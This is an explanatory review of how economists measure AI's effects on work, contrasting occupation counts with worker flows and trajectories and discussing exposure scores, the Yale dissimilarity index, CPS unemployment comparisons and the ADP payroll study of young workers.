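# Worker Trajectories and Occupational Shifts in the Evidence on AI and Jobs

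## Occupation counts, worker flows and individual histories

Economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work rely mostly on occupation counts. An occupation count, or stock, is the number of people employed in an occupation, such as paralegal, at one date. A worker trajectory is one person's record of employment, pay and occupation over time. Much of the public worry about AI concerns trajectories: whether someone who loses a job to the technology finds another, how long the search takes, and what the new job pays. Counts are far easier to get, because a statistical office can produce one by surveying a new sample of households or employers each year, while a trajectory requires data that follow the same person.

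An occupation can shrink by a tenth without any of its workers losing income, and hundreds of workers can lose their livelihoods in an occupation whose headcount stays the same.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected in its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026) that office and administrative support occupations would lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, more than any other major group. This is a net figure, which could result from employers not replacing workers who retire over the decade or from mass layoffs partly offset by hiring. The BLS method cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it assumes full employment in 2035, so almost no one in the projection is left unemployed by the shift between occupations.

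### The arithmetic behind a count

Worker flows, the movements of people into and out of jobs over a period, determine how a count changes:

change in the count = hires + switches in − separations − switches out

A separation is the end of a job for any reason, including quitting, retirement and layoff. Here, a switch means a change of occupation within the same employer, so that no one is counted twice. Anyone who leaves their employer counts as a separation, whatever they do next. A paralegal who moves from one law firm to another adds one separation and one hire, so the number of paralegals doesn't change.

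This is an accounting identity, true by definition. Wolf and Lockard (2018), in *Occupational separations*, write a version of it for BLS that sorts people by where they come from and where they go:

net employment change = (D + G) − (B + C)

Here D is the number of workers who arrive from other occupations, G the number who enter from outside the labor force, B the number who transfer to other occupations, and C the number who leave the labor force. Wolf and Lockard point out that a group with 50 entrants and 100 separations has the same net loss as a group with 150 entrants and 200 separations. They stress that the flows for any one occupation have no fixed relation to each other, so one cannot calculate them from the net change.

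Their scheme has no separate category for the unemployed, people who want a job and lack one. This does little harm to its purpose of telling job seekers how many openings to expect, because an employer needs a replacement regardless of why the last person left. But it is a serious limitation for studying displacement, the loss of an established job through the employer's decision rather than the worker's conduct or choice.

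The flows are also much larger than the net changes. According to BLS (2026), US employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025, against 62.8 million separations. Most separations are voluntary. In June 2026, 3.2 million of the 5.3 million separations were quits and 1.8 million were layoffs and discharges, as reported in BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026). Employers therefore laid off or discharged several times as many workers that month as the number of jobs the economy added on net in all of 2025.

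### One occupation, three histories

Take an occupation that starts the year with 1,000 workers, and suppose that nobody switches occupation without changing employer.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave by choice | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Lose their jobs in layoffs | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| New hires | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Workers at the end | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |

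In case A, the 150 leavers all move to other work at equal pay, and none of the original 1,000 workers (the incumbents) is worse off. But employers hired only 50 people, when they would have hired 150 to keep the occupation at a steady size. The 100 people who were not hired may be worse off. Their loss could be serious if they had spent years training for this work, or close to nothing if their next-best job pays the same. A researcher who follows only incumbents would find no harm, because these 100 people do not appear in the occupation's personnel files. Payroll and hiring records are needed to determine whether AI has already closed off entry in this way.

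In case B, employers lay off 100 people, who stay out of work. Employers still replace the 50 who leave by choice, so newcomers get the usual number of jobs and the harm falls on incumbents. The count drops from 1,000 to 900, as in case A.

In case C, employers lay off 200 workers and hire 200 cheaper ones, so the count does not change. Twice as many workers are displaced as in case B, and the 200 new hires presumably prefer this job to their alternatives. A survey of job loss might also miss some of these layoffs. BLS's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines displaced workers as people whose plant or company closed or moved, who had too little work to do, or whose position or shift the employer abolished. The positions in case C still exist, filled by other people, so someone who lost one could reasonably answer that none of those reasons applied.

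BLS also publishes occupational openings, which it computes as separations from the occupation plus the net change in employment. BLS's *Occupational openings and separations* notes that flat or declining occupations often have openings, and that in most occupations departures create many more openings than growth does. If everyone in the example who leaves or loses a job also leaves the occupation, the formula gives 50 openings in cases A and B and 200 in case C. The employer in case C dismissed the most people but offers career seekers the most opportunities. The openings figure is the right one for a student choosing a course, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how existing workers were doing.

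Real occupations mix these cases. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) studies the long decline of routine jobs, meaning work that follows well-defined procedures. It matches individuals' records from one month to the next in the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey, between 1976 and 2012. Three changes accounted for nearly two-thirds of the decline: fewer unemployed people moved into routine jobs, fewer people entered them from outside the labor force, and more routine workers left the labor force. Changes in the behavior of young people contributed most.

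Much of that looks like case A, in which fewer newcomers are hired. But some of the unemployed people who stopped finding routine jobs had held one before, so a fall in hiring also hurts workers who have been laid off. Cortes and colleagues observe that the right policy could depend on whether the decline comes from entrants choosing other work or from prime-age workers dropping out. Occupation counts don't distinguish between these causes.

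### Average pay when the people change

Average pay has the same weakness as the headcount. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 workers earn $40,000 and 900 earn $60,000, for an average of $58,000. If employers lay off the 100 lower-paid workers and leave the other salaries unchanged, the average rises 3.4 percent to $60,000.

If a share *s* of the workers leave, and the leavers earned *L* on average while the stayers earn *S*, the average salary rises by *s* × (*S* − *L*) even though nobody's salary has changed. Here the distortion is 0.1 × $20,000, or $2,000. Economists call this a composition effect, because the average changes with the mix of workers.

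Average pay can also fall. If all 1,000 workers in case C earned $60,000 and the 200 replacements earn $45,000, the average falls to $57,000, although the 800 workers who stayed took no cut. A reader of the averages would conclude that pay had risen in the first example, where 100 people lost everything they earned there, and had fallen by a mild 5 percent in the second, where the 200 people who left bore the entire loss.

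A repeated cross-section surveys a new sample at each date, so it cannot by itself separate composition effects from raises and cuts. A longitudinal panel can, because it observes the same people at several dates. In the first example, it would show 900 flat salaries and 100 that stopped.

### Three meanings of recovery

Even when the data follow a displaced worker over time, researchers and officials use "recovery" for at least three different things: having a job again, earning as much as before, and earning as much as similar workers who never lost their jobs. The third requires a comparison group of similar workers not affected by the layoff, whose earnings are used to estimate what the displaced worker would have earned without it.

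Suppose a worker earns $60,000, loses the job at the end of April in year 1, and starts a new one in January of year 2. Similar workers get a $2,000 raise every year.

| Year | Displaced worker's earnings | Similar workers' earnings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $62,000 | $42,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $64,000 | $14,000 |
| 3 | $55,000 | $66,000 | $11,000 |
| 4 | $60,000 | $68,000 | $8,000 |

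This person had a job again at the start of year 2 and returned to their earlier pay in year 4, but still earns less than similar workers. Compared with those workers' earnings, the layoff has cost $75,000 so far. Using the person's own old salary as the baseline would put the loss at $55,000 and treat it as over.

The third sense is closest to what people mean when they ask what a layoff cost someone, and economists who estimate earnings losses from wage records use it. "Recovery" without a qualifier means catching up with the comparison group. This is not always the most demanding test. If AI lowers pay across an occupation, so that similar workers' pay falls from $60,000 to $54,000, a displaced worker whose new job pays $54,000 has caught up with them but earns $6,000 less than before. The comparison isolates the cost of losing the job only if the shock did not also affect the comparison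 workers.

Official figures already show the first two senses diverging. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to BLS. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, almost the same as the 65.7 percent in the survey two years earlier. But among those who had gone from one full-time wage or salary job to another and reported their old earnings, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent.

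Even the 49 percent figure overstates recovery, because it leaves out everyone who was still jobless or had found only part-time work. It also combines people who lost a job a month before the interview with people who had had three years to recover. The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot measure the third kind of recovery, and it does not record AI as a reason for job loss.

### How researchers score exposure to AI

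To connect these data to AI, most researchers use an AI exposure score. They score each occupation by how far AI could do its tasks, or by how often people have been observed using AI for them.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the most influential one. They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks, 19,265 of them in the version they used. For each task the question was whether a large language model (LLM, the type of system behind ChatGPT) could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. Raters gave one of three main labels:

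- E0: no, or only with a loss of quality.
- E1: yes, with the language model alone.
- E2: not with the model alone, but yes with additional software that someone could build on top of it.

Human annotators applied the rubric mostly to broader work activities, and OpenAI's GPT-4 applied a similar rubric to every task. An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks that qualify, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones. Eloundou and colleagues report three versions of the score. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight.

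An occupation with four core tasks, weighted two each, and two supplemental tasks, weighted one each, has a total weight of ten. If two of the core tasks are E1, alpha is 0.4. If another core task and one supplemental task are E2, their combined weight is three, so beta is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 and zeta is 0.7. Later studies mostly use beta. On that measure, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

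The half weight on E2 tasks is a convention, and the number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recomputed the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. Using the 2023 ratings, they counted 5.5 million workers with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Exposure scores also depend on the rater. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a replication in which Yin and co-authors gave the original rubric to three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) and got average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6.

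A newer family of scores starts from what people actually do with AI. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, published a measure they call observed exposure. They match Claude conversations, and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude, to O*NET tasks. As Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula, a task's coverage is the product of three terms:

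coverage = [at least 100 work-related uses] × [beta of at least 0.5] × *a*

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor *a* ranges from 0.5, where people only use Claude for help with the task, to 1, where Claude does the task outright. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time. If workers spend 40 percent of their time on a fully automated task, 20 percent on one where Claude only assists, and the rest on uncovered tasks, the score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

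Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure (beta) is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. The 2023 raters labeled authorizing drug refills fully exposed, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it.

### Why exposure is not adoption

AI adoption is the actual use of AI by a given worker or employer. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes usage, which is what workers are doing with AI, from theoretical exposure, which is what they could be doing with it. Eloundou and colleagues state that they do not predict the timing of adoption and that their exposure score does not distinguish tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. In *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues criticize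 exposure measures for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt a feasible technology.

Observed exposure is closer to a measure of adoption, but it falls short for two reasons. First, the middle bracket in the formula gives a zero to any task that the 2023 raters marked E0, however often people use Claude for it, so the newer score depends partly on the older one. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes for this reason that a hybrid of this type cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption. Second, the data come from one company's product. Mouchel and colleagues find positive coverage for only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match, and a zero might mean that nobody uses AI for the task, that adoption is slow, or that workers use a competitor's tool.

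The scoring method also credits AI requests to tasks regardless of who makes them. A request to draft a lease might come from a paralegal, a landlord or a law student. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026, combine three theoretical scores with two usage scores, one from Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot. BLS warns that even the usage scores do not directly measure whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job, and that the categories do not estimate the probability of adoption or the replacement of workers. The news site TechInformed counted 206 occupations in the highest category, including web developers and customer service representatives.

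Researchers use the scores anyway. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* calls them a useful but imperfect proxy, needed because there are no detailed measurements of how workers use AI and how firms adopt it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current usage, so a study that finds clerical jobs shrinking could support opposite conclusions about AI depending on which score it used.

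Exposure scores are hard to use for studying individual histories, mainly because they are assigned to occupations rather than workers. Two customer service representatives get the same score even if only one works for a company that uses a chatbot to handle calls. Suppose a fifth of the workers in an occupation have employers that adopt AI, and their earnings fall by 10 percent while everyone else's stay the same. Average earnings in the occupation fall by about 2 percent, which a survey could easily miss.

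It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a decline it did not cause. Pay or employment might fall in a highly exposed occupation where hardly any employer has adopted AI, because firms there over-hired during the pandemic or because tariffs hit their customers. Brookings lists both among the rival explanations for recent differences between occupations. Telling these cases apart requires data on which employers adopted AI, when they did, and what then happened to their workers.

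## What occupation counts and one-time surveys show

Few data sets record which employers use AI, so researchers who want a quick answer usually check whether the mix of occupations across the whole economy is changing unusually fast. The best-known attempt is from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee released its first report on the subject on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, as a repeated cross-section to compare the years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet.

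### The dissimilarity index

The Yale team's measure is a dissimilarity index, defined as half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment:

D = ½ × Σ | share of occupation *i* now − share of occupation *i* at the start |

The formula halves the sum because it counts every shift twice, once in the occupation that loses share and once in the one that gains it. The result is the smallest fraction of workers who would have to change occupations to restore the original mix.

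Take an economy of 1,000 workers and three occupations.

| Occupation | Workers at the start | Workers later | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 300 (30%) | 240 (24%) | −6 points |
| Sales workers | 500 (50%) | 520 (52%) | +2 points |
| Care aides | 200 (20%) | 240 (24%) | +4 points |

The absolute changes add up to 12 points, and the index is half that, or 6 percent. It would be the same whether 60 clerks retired and 60 young people started careers in sales and care, or employers laid off 60 clerks who now sell phones or work as care aides for two-thirds of their old pay.

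The index works even less well when laid-off workers find no new jobs. If the 60 clerks stay out of work and nobody else moves, employment falls to 940 and the clerks' share falls to 25.5 percent. With shares that cover only people at work, the index is then 4.5 percent, lower than if everyone had a job. If employers laid off a tenth of the workers in every occupation, the index would be zero. It measures how much the mix of jobs has changed, and mass unemployment need not change the mix much.

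In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Yale team reported that the percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had barely moved in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The occupational mix had changed marginally faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT came out, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, described a February 2026 update. The mix was still changing, but the pace had not picked up enough to indicate a massive shift, and people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before.

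The length of unemployment is a useful addition because it concerns people who have lost work. But the average can fall as layoffs begin. If 100 people have been unemployed for an average of 20 weeks, and 50 people who were laid off two weeks ago join them, the average drops to 14 weeks. The figure also leaves out people who quickly took a worse job.

### Unemployment among the most exposed workers

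A more direct test is to sort workers by the AI exposure of their occupation and compare unemployment rates. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag did this in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (2025), written for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank. They split occupations into five equal groups using an exposure score by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth.

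Displaced workers might also stop looking for work, and then they would not count as unemployed. To check this, Eckhardt and Goldschlag calculated the probability that a worker would be out of the labor force a year later, which requires linking a respondent's answers across interviews. The most exposed workers had the lowest probability of leaving, and that probability had been roughly flat since 2022. They changed occupations more often than other workers, but no more often than in mid-2022 and less often than before the pandemic. Their chance of moving to a less exposed occupation was well below its 2018 level.

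Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the exercise with four other exposure measures and found broadly similar trends. Two of them, the two that researchers built by having a language model rate tasks, showed a small relative increase in unemployment for the most exposed workers between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The increase was about 0.2 points with the GPT-4 version of the score by Eloundou and colleagues, and about 0.3 points with a score by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang.

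In *What is really happening to jobs?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2026), Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal extended the EIG series by rerunning the original code on newer data. Unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. They read this as a sign of a generally softening labor market rather than of job losses caused by AI.

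That reading is reasonable for the whole period, but the two sets of figures together are less reassuring than either one alone. If both series start from the same point in 2022, unemployment has risen by almost half a point among the most exposed workers since early 2025 and fallen by about a tenth of a point among the least exposed. The gap in favor of exposed workers shrank from 0.64 points to 0.08. Some of this could be sampling noise or a small difference in how the starting period was averaged. Still, the recent change is in the direction that AI-driven job loss would produce.

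Comparing percentage points can also give a different result from comparing proportions, because exposed workers start from lower unemployment. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) divides occupations at the median of a different exposure score. In the two years before ChatGPT, unemployment averaged 4.1 percent in the more exposed half and 5.8 percent in the less exposed half. A rise of 0.77 points from 4.1 percent would be a 19 percent increase, while a rise of 0.85 points from 5.8 percent would be a 15 percent increase.

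Chen and colleagues then estimated the effect of AI with a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in less exposed occupations from the change in more exposed ones. The simple version estimated that AI raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points. But unemployment in the two groups was already moving differently before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which makes that estimate unreliable. They therefore weighted the less exposed occupations so that their combined unemployment path before the release matched that of the more exposed ones, and the estimated effect became negligible.

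Dominski and Lee, cited by Chen and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They used exposure scores that change as AI models improve and found that rising exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Overall, the CPS evidence up to 2025 leans towards little or no effect on unemployment, but the results depend on the exposure score and on how a study handles trends already under way.

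### What employers report

Surveys of businesses have also found small effects. The Census Bureau regularly surveys US firms about AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag reported that about 95 percent of firms saw no net impact on their employment. Of those that did, about as many reported an increase as a decrease. For the following six months, 6.5 percent of firms expected AI to increase their employment and 6.1 percent expected a decrease. SIEPR found much the same in 2026.

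These answers provide little information about individual workers, because the question is about net employment. If a company uses AI as a reason to replace experienced staff with cheaper hires, as in case C, its manager could truthfully report no impact because net employment has not changed. Total employment can also change when equal numbers of firms grow and shrink. If 50 firms each add two people and 50 others each cut 40, the net loss is 1,900 jobs.

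Low adoption limits what any of the early results can show. In mid-2025 only about 9 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. By 2026 the figure was about 20 percent, but part of that increase comes from a change in November 2025, when the bureau began asking about any use of AI in the business. A null result from 2024 is mostly evidence about an economy in which few firms used AI.

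### How a displaced worker drops out of view

Suppose employers lay off 100 of 1,000 employed paralegals. In the next month's survey, unemployment among paralegals is 10 percent. A year later, 70 of the 100 work in other occupations, 20 have stopped looking and 10 are still searching. The unemployment rate for paralegals is now 10 out of 910, or 1.1 percent. If most of the 70 took a large pay cut, no unemployment figure reflects it, because the survey classifies employed people by their current job.

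The former paralegals can even skew the comparison in the wrong direction. Some of them will have taken jobs in shops or warehouses, where new hires are often the first to lose their jobs when business slows. The CPS classifies unemployed people by the last job they held, so a former paralegal who loses a warehouse job adds to the unemployment of the less exposed group, although the trouble began in an exposed occupation.

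Unemployment rates by AI exposure classify people by their last job, so they leave out people who have never worked. Eckhardt and Goldschlag estimated that these new entrants make up about 10 percent of the unemployed. AI could plausibly affect entrants first. A study of payroll records from the company ADP, for example, found that employment fell among the youngest workers in exposed occupations but was stable or rose among older workers in those occupations.

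Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked separately at young workers and recent graduates, and found unemployment rising slowly for both the exposed and the less exposed. They consider the omission of people who have never had a job negligible here, because this group makes up less than 1 percent of workers aged 22 to 27. But it could be a larger share of unemployed young workers. For example, if 6 percent of the age group were unemployed and 0.6 percent had never worked, one in ten of the unemployed would be missing from the chart.

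One way around the problem is to assign exposure by field of study instead of last job. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, does this with college majors. It finds that for the most AI-exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. An unemployment rate sorted by last occupation would miss much of this, because a graduate from an exposed major who becomes a barista is counted as an employed barista.

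Employment status is a coarse measure. The CPS counts anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so a freelance translator who has lost half of their clients still counts as an employed translator.

### False moves and changing categories

Occupation data contain errors. CPS interviewers write down a description of each person's job, and Census Bureau coders translate it into one of several hundred codes. Since 1994, interviewers have in most months asked whether the job has changed and carried the old code forward if it has not. But households spend four months in the survey, eight months out and four more in, and coders code the job from scratch when a household returns. Someone who calls the same job "office manager" one year and "administrative assistant" the next can appear to have changed occupation.

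Coding errors affect any comparison of workers' occupations across a year, including the occupation-switching rates that Eckhardt and Goldschlag calculated. Suppose that 5 percent of workers really change occupation in a year and that coders mistakenly give 10 percent of the others a new code. The measured switching rate would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 percent. If real switching doubled to 10 percent, the measured rate would rise by less than a third, to 19 percent. Flat switching rates are therefore weaker evidence of stability than flat unemployment rates. Miscoding affects occupation counts less because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it still puts some exposed workers in unexposed groups and vice versa, which blurs any difference between the groups.

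People can also change occupation in the data because their duties change. Federal agencies classify workers by what they do, regardless of job title. When a job fits two occupations, coders should choose the one that requires more skill, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*. If software takes over a clerk's routine work and the clerk spends the day on bookkeeping instead, the correct code may change from one year to the next, which shifts the occupational mix even though the clerk's employer and salary stay the same.

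Officials also revise the list of occupations. In 2010 they widened the definition of market research analysts to include people who design marketing campaigns, so later figures can't be compared with earlier ones. Data scientists became a separate occupation in the 2018 revision. BLS projects that their number will grow by 35 percent over a decade, according to TechInformed, but its main employer survey has no separate figure for them before May 2021.

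### Three years of employers in one estimate

That survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), is the most detailed source of US occupation counts. It covers approximately 830 occupations, with estimates for states and metropolitan areas. This detail is possible because each set of estimates draws on 1.1 million establishments, which employ about 57 percent of US workers. BLS reaches that number by pooling six half-yearly samples from three years, so the estimates for May 2023 combine samples from November 2020 through May 2023.

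Pooling makes any sudden change show up later in the published figures. Suppose an occupation of 100,000 people shrinks by 20 percent between one November sample and the next May sample, while total employment at the surveyed establishments stays the same. If each sample has equal weight, the published figures would be roughly as follows.

| Annual estimate | Samples taken after the cut | Published count |
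|---|---|---|
| First May | 1 of 6 | 96,700 |
| Second May | 3 of 6 | 90,000 |
| Third May | 5 of 6 | 83,300 |
| Fourth May | 6 of 6 | 80,000 |

These numbers would show a steady decline over four years instead of a drop in a single winter. BLS updates each establishment's total employment using recent payroll tax data, but it still takes much of the occupational mix from the older samples. It also fills in data for establishments that did not respond, or that it never sampled, using up to ten similar ones.

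The timing of the samples makes them awkward for studying generative AI. The May 2025 estimates still include the November 2022 sample, whose reference date was before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month. The May 2026 estimates will be the first based entirely on later samples, and BLS would normally publish them in spring 2027.

BLS does not encourage using OEWS data for time-series analysis. The survey excludes the self-employed, so it misses the freelance writers and translators who may have been among the first to lose work to AI. It also does not record age, so a hiring freeze for beginners looks the same in its data as a wave of early retirements.

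The confidential records behind the estimates are more useful. *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey* (Dey and Handwerker, 2016) found that of the 2.8 million private establishments that BLS sampled between 1999 and 2014, nearly 1.3 million entered the sample more than once, most often exactly three years apart. A researcher with access could see whether a call center cut its service representatives after 2022. But the records follow establishments, not employees, so they would not show where the representatives went.

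### From averages to people

Better coding and faster surveys would not prevent the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, although immigrants were more likely than other residents to be illiterate. This was because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read.

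The same reversal can happen with AI exposure. Suppose that one in ten workers in the most exposed occupations has an employer that replaces staff with AI, and that unemployment among these workers rises from 4 to 10 percent. For the other nine in ten, it falls from 4 to 3.5 percent because demand for their work is strong. Average unemployment in the exposed group then rises by only 0.15 points, to 4.15 percent. If unemployment in the least exposed group rises by 0.9 points because construction is slow, exposed workers as a group look safer, and the comparison doesn't show the 6-point rise among those whose employers replaced staff with AI.

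AI may also harm people outside the exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that person some of the others' work and can let a low-skilled worker go. The exposed worker keeps their job, while the one let go may be in an occupation with a low exposure score. Comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones would then make AI appear to protect workers.

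Studies of average earnings by occupation have the same difficulty, and their results conflict. Chen and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's release raised average weekly earnings in more exposed occupations by $89, in 2010 prices. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent in the bottom quarter of the wage distribution, while top earners saw no significant change.

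The two papers use different exposure scores, comparison groups and time periods, any of which could explain the disagreement. The earnings data also changed in April 2024, when the CPS replaced its fixed cap of $2,884 a week on earnings in the public data with the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners. Unless researchers correct for it, that change alone would raise measured pay in well-paid occupations, many of which are highly exposed.

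Even with perfect wage data, averages like these would be hard to interpret because they also shift when the mix of workers changes. Edlich and Slok interpret their result as firms holding down wages instead of cutting staff. Firms would produce the same pattern if they replaced experienced workers with newcomers and kept headcount the same, which would be much worse for the people replaced.

### What the counts can rule out

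The team behind the Yale index concedes that its method might miss small, early changes but maintains that it would clearly detect large ones. That seems right for large job losses. The blogger Dave Friedman argues that AI has already changed work but that tools like the Yale index cannot detect it, which is too strong a claim.

SIEPR's figures give a rough ceiling on unemployment caused by AI among the most exposed workers. If AI caused the entire 0.77-point rise in these workers' unemployment, which would otherwise have stayed the same, then fewer than one in a hundred of them were unemployed because of AI at the time of the survey. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The smallest effect these surveys can rule out depends on their sample sizes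 and the comparison group, but if AI had already raised the national rate by even two points, the CPS would show it.

The household survey (CPS) is fast and representative, which the more detailed sources mostly are not. It provides new unemployment figures every month and samples households across the whole country, including self-employed people and those without work. Payroll companies and software vendors have data only on their own customers. The CPS is therefore the first place to check claims that AI has already put millions of Americans out of work.

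A low percentage can still represent many people. If the most exposed fifth of occupations holds a fifth of the US labor force, or roughly 34 million workers, then 0.77 percent is about 260,000 people. The ceiling also covers only people who were still looking for work when surveyed. It excludes workers who gave up looking and those who found a new job at lower pay, whom the survey records as employed.

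## Payroll and employer records of hiring and departures

Payroll records list every employee in every pay period, so researchers can see when each person joined and left an employer. They can then measure how much of a fall in employment came from fewer hires and how much from more departures, which helps to show who is harmed. The distinction also matters for policy, because severance pay and unemployment benefits can help workers whose employers dismissed them, as in case B, but would not reach most of the people shut out by a hiring slowdown, as in case A.

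### The ADP study

The most influential study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. It revises an analysis first released in August 2025. The sample includes only full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 through June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. About 30 percent of the records have no job title, so the researchers used the person's most recent known occupation where possible. They then sorted occupations into five equal groups, mainly by the beta exposure score.

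Across all ages they found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure of 19 percent compares these two changes:

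shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

For every 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If employment had grown as fast as it did in less exposed occupations, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall is 210 jobs, or 19 percent of 1,100. Only 110 of these jobs existed in November 2022, and the other 100 would have been added at the faster growth rate. The 19 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that one in five young workers in exposed occupations lost their job.

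The comparison also involves two almost entirely different sets of people, because anyone who was 23 or older in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026 and left the age group. So although ADP's records are longitudinal, the 19 percent figure works like a repeated cross-section. It describes how many jobs there are for people in their early twenties, not what happened to the people who held those jobs in 2022. Most of them are now in the 26-to-30 group, where employment grew about 5 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance.

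The gap has widened from 15 percent, by the same measure, in the data up to July 2025. The more widely reported figures of 13 and 16 percent from earlier versions of the study are not comparable, because they came from regressions that compared workers within the same firm. Those regressions have since become less reliable. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their original sample rules to the improved data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (roughly percent) and was no longer statistically significant. The decline for the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8 log points. The new headline figure requires no modeling choices, but it does not filter out shocks to particular firms.

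### Fewer hires, and an ambiguity about exits

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent from it the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm's payroll. They divide the twelve-month total of each by the headcount at the start. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and exposure levels. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth, while a gap opened between their hiring rates. Movements between age groups and between more and less exposed occupations did not change enough to explain the pattern.

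This is good evidence against mass layoffs of young workers in exposed jobs at these firms. It is weaker evidence against a modest rise in layoffs, because the payroll records don't distinguish quits from layoffs. People quit less when other jobs are hard to find, and that drop can hide a rise in layoffs. Suppose that in a normal year, 25 of 100 young workers quit and employers lay off 5. If 15 quit and employers lay off 10 the next year, the separation rate falls from 30 to 25 percent even though layoffs have doubled. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with college degrees.

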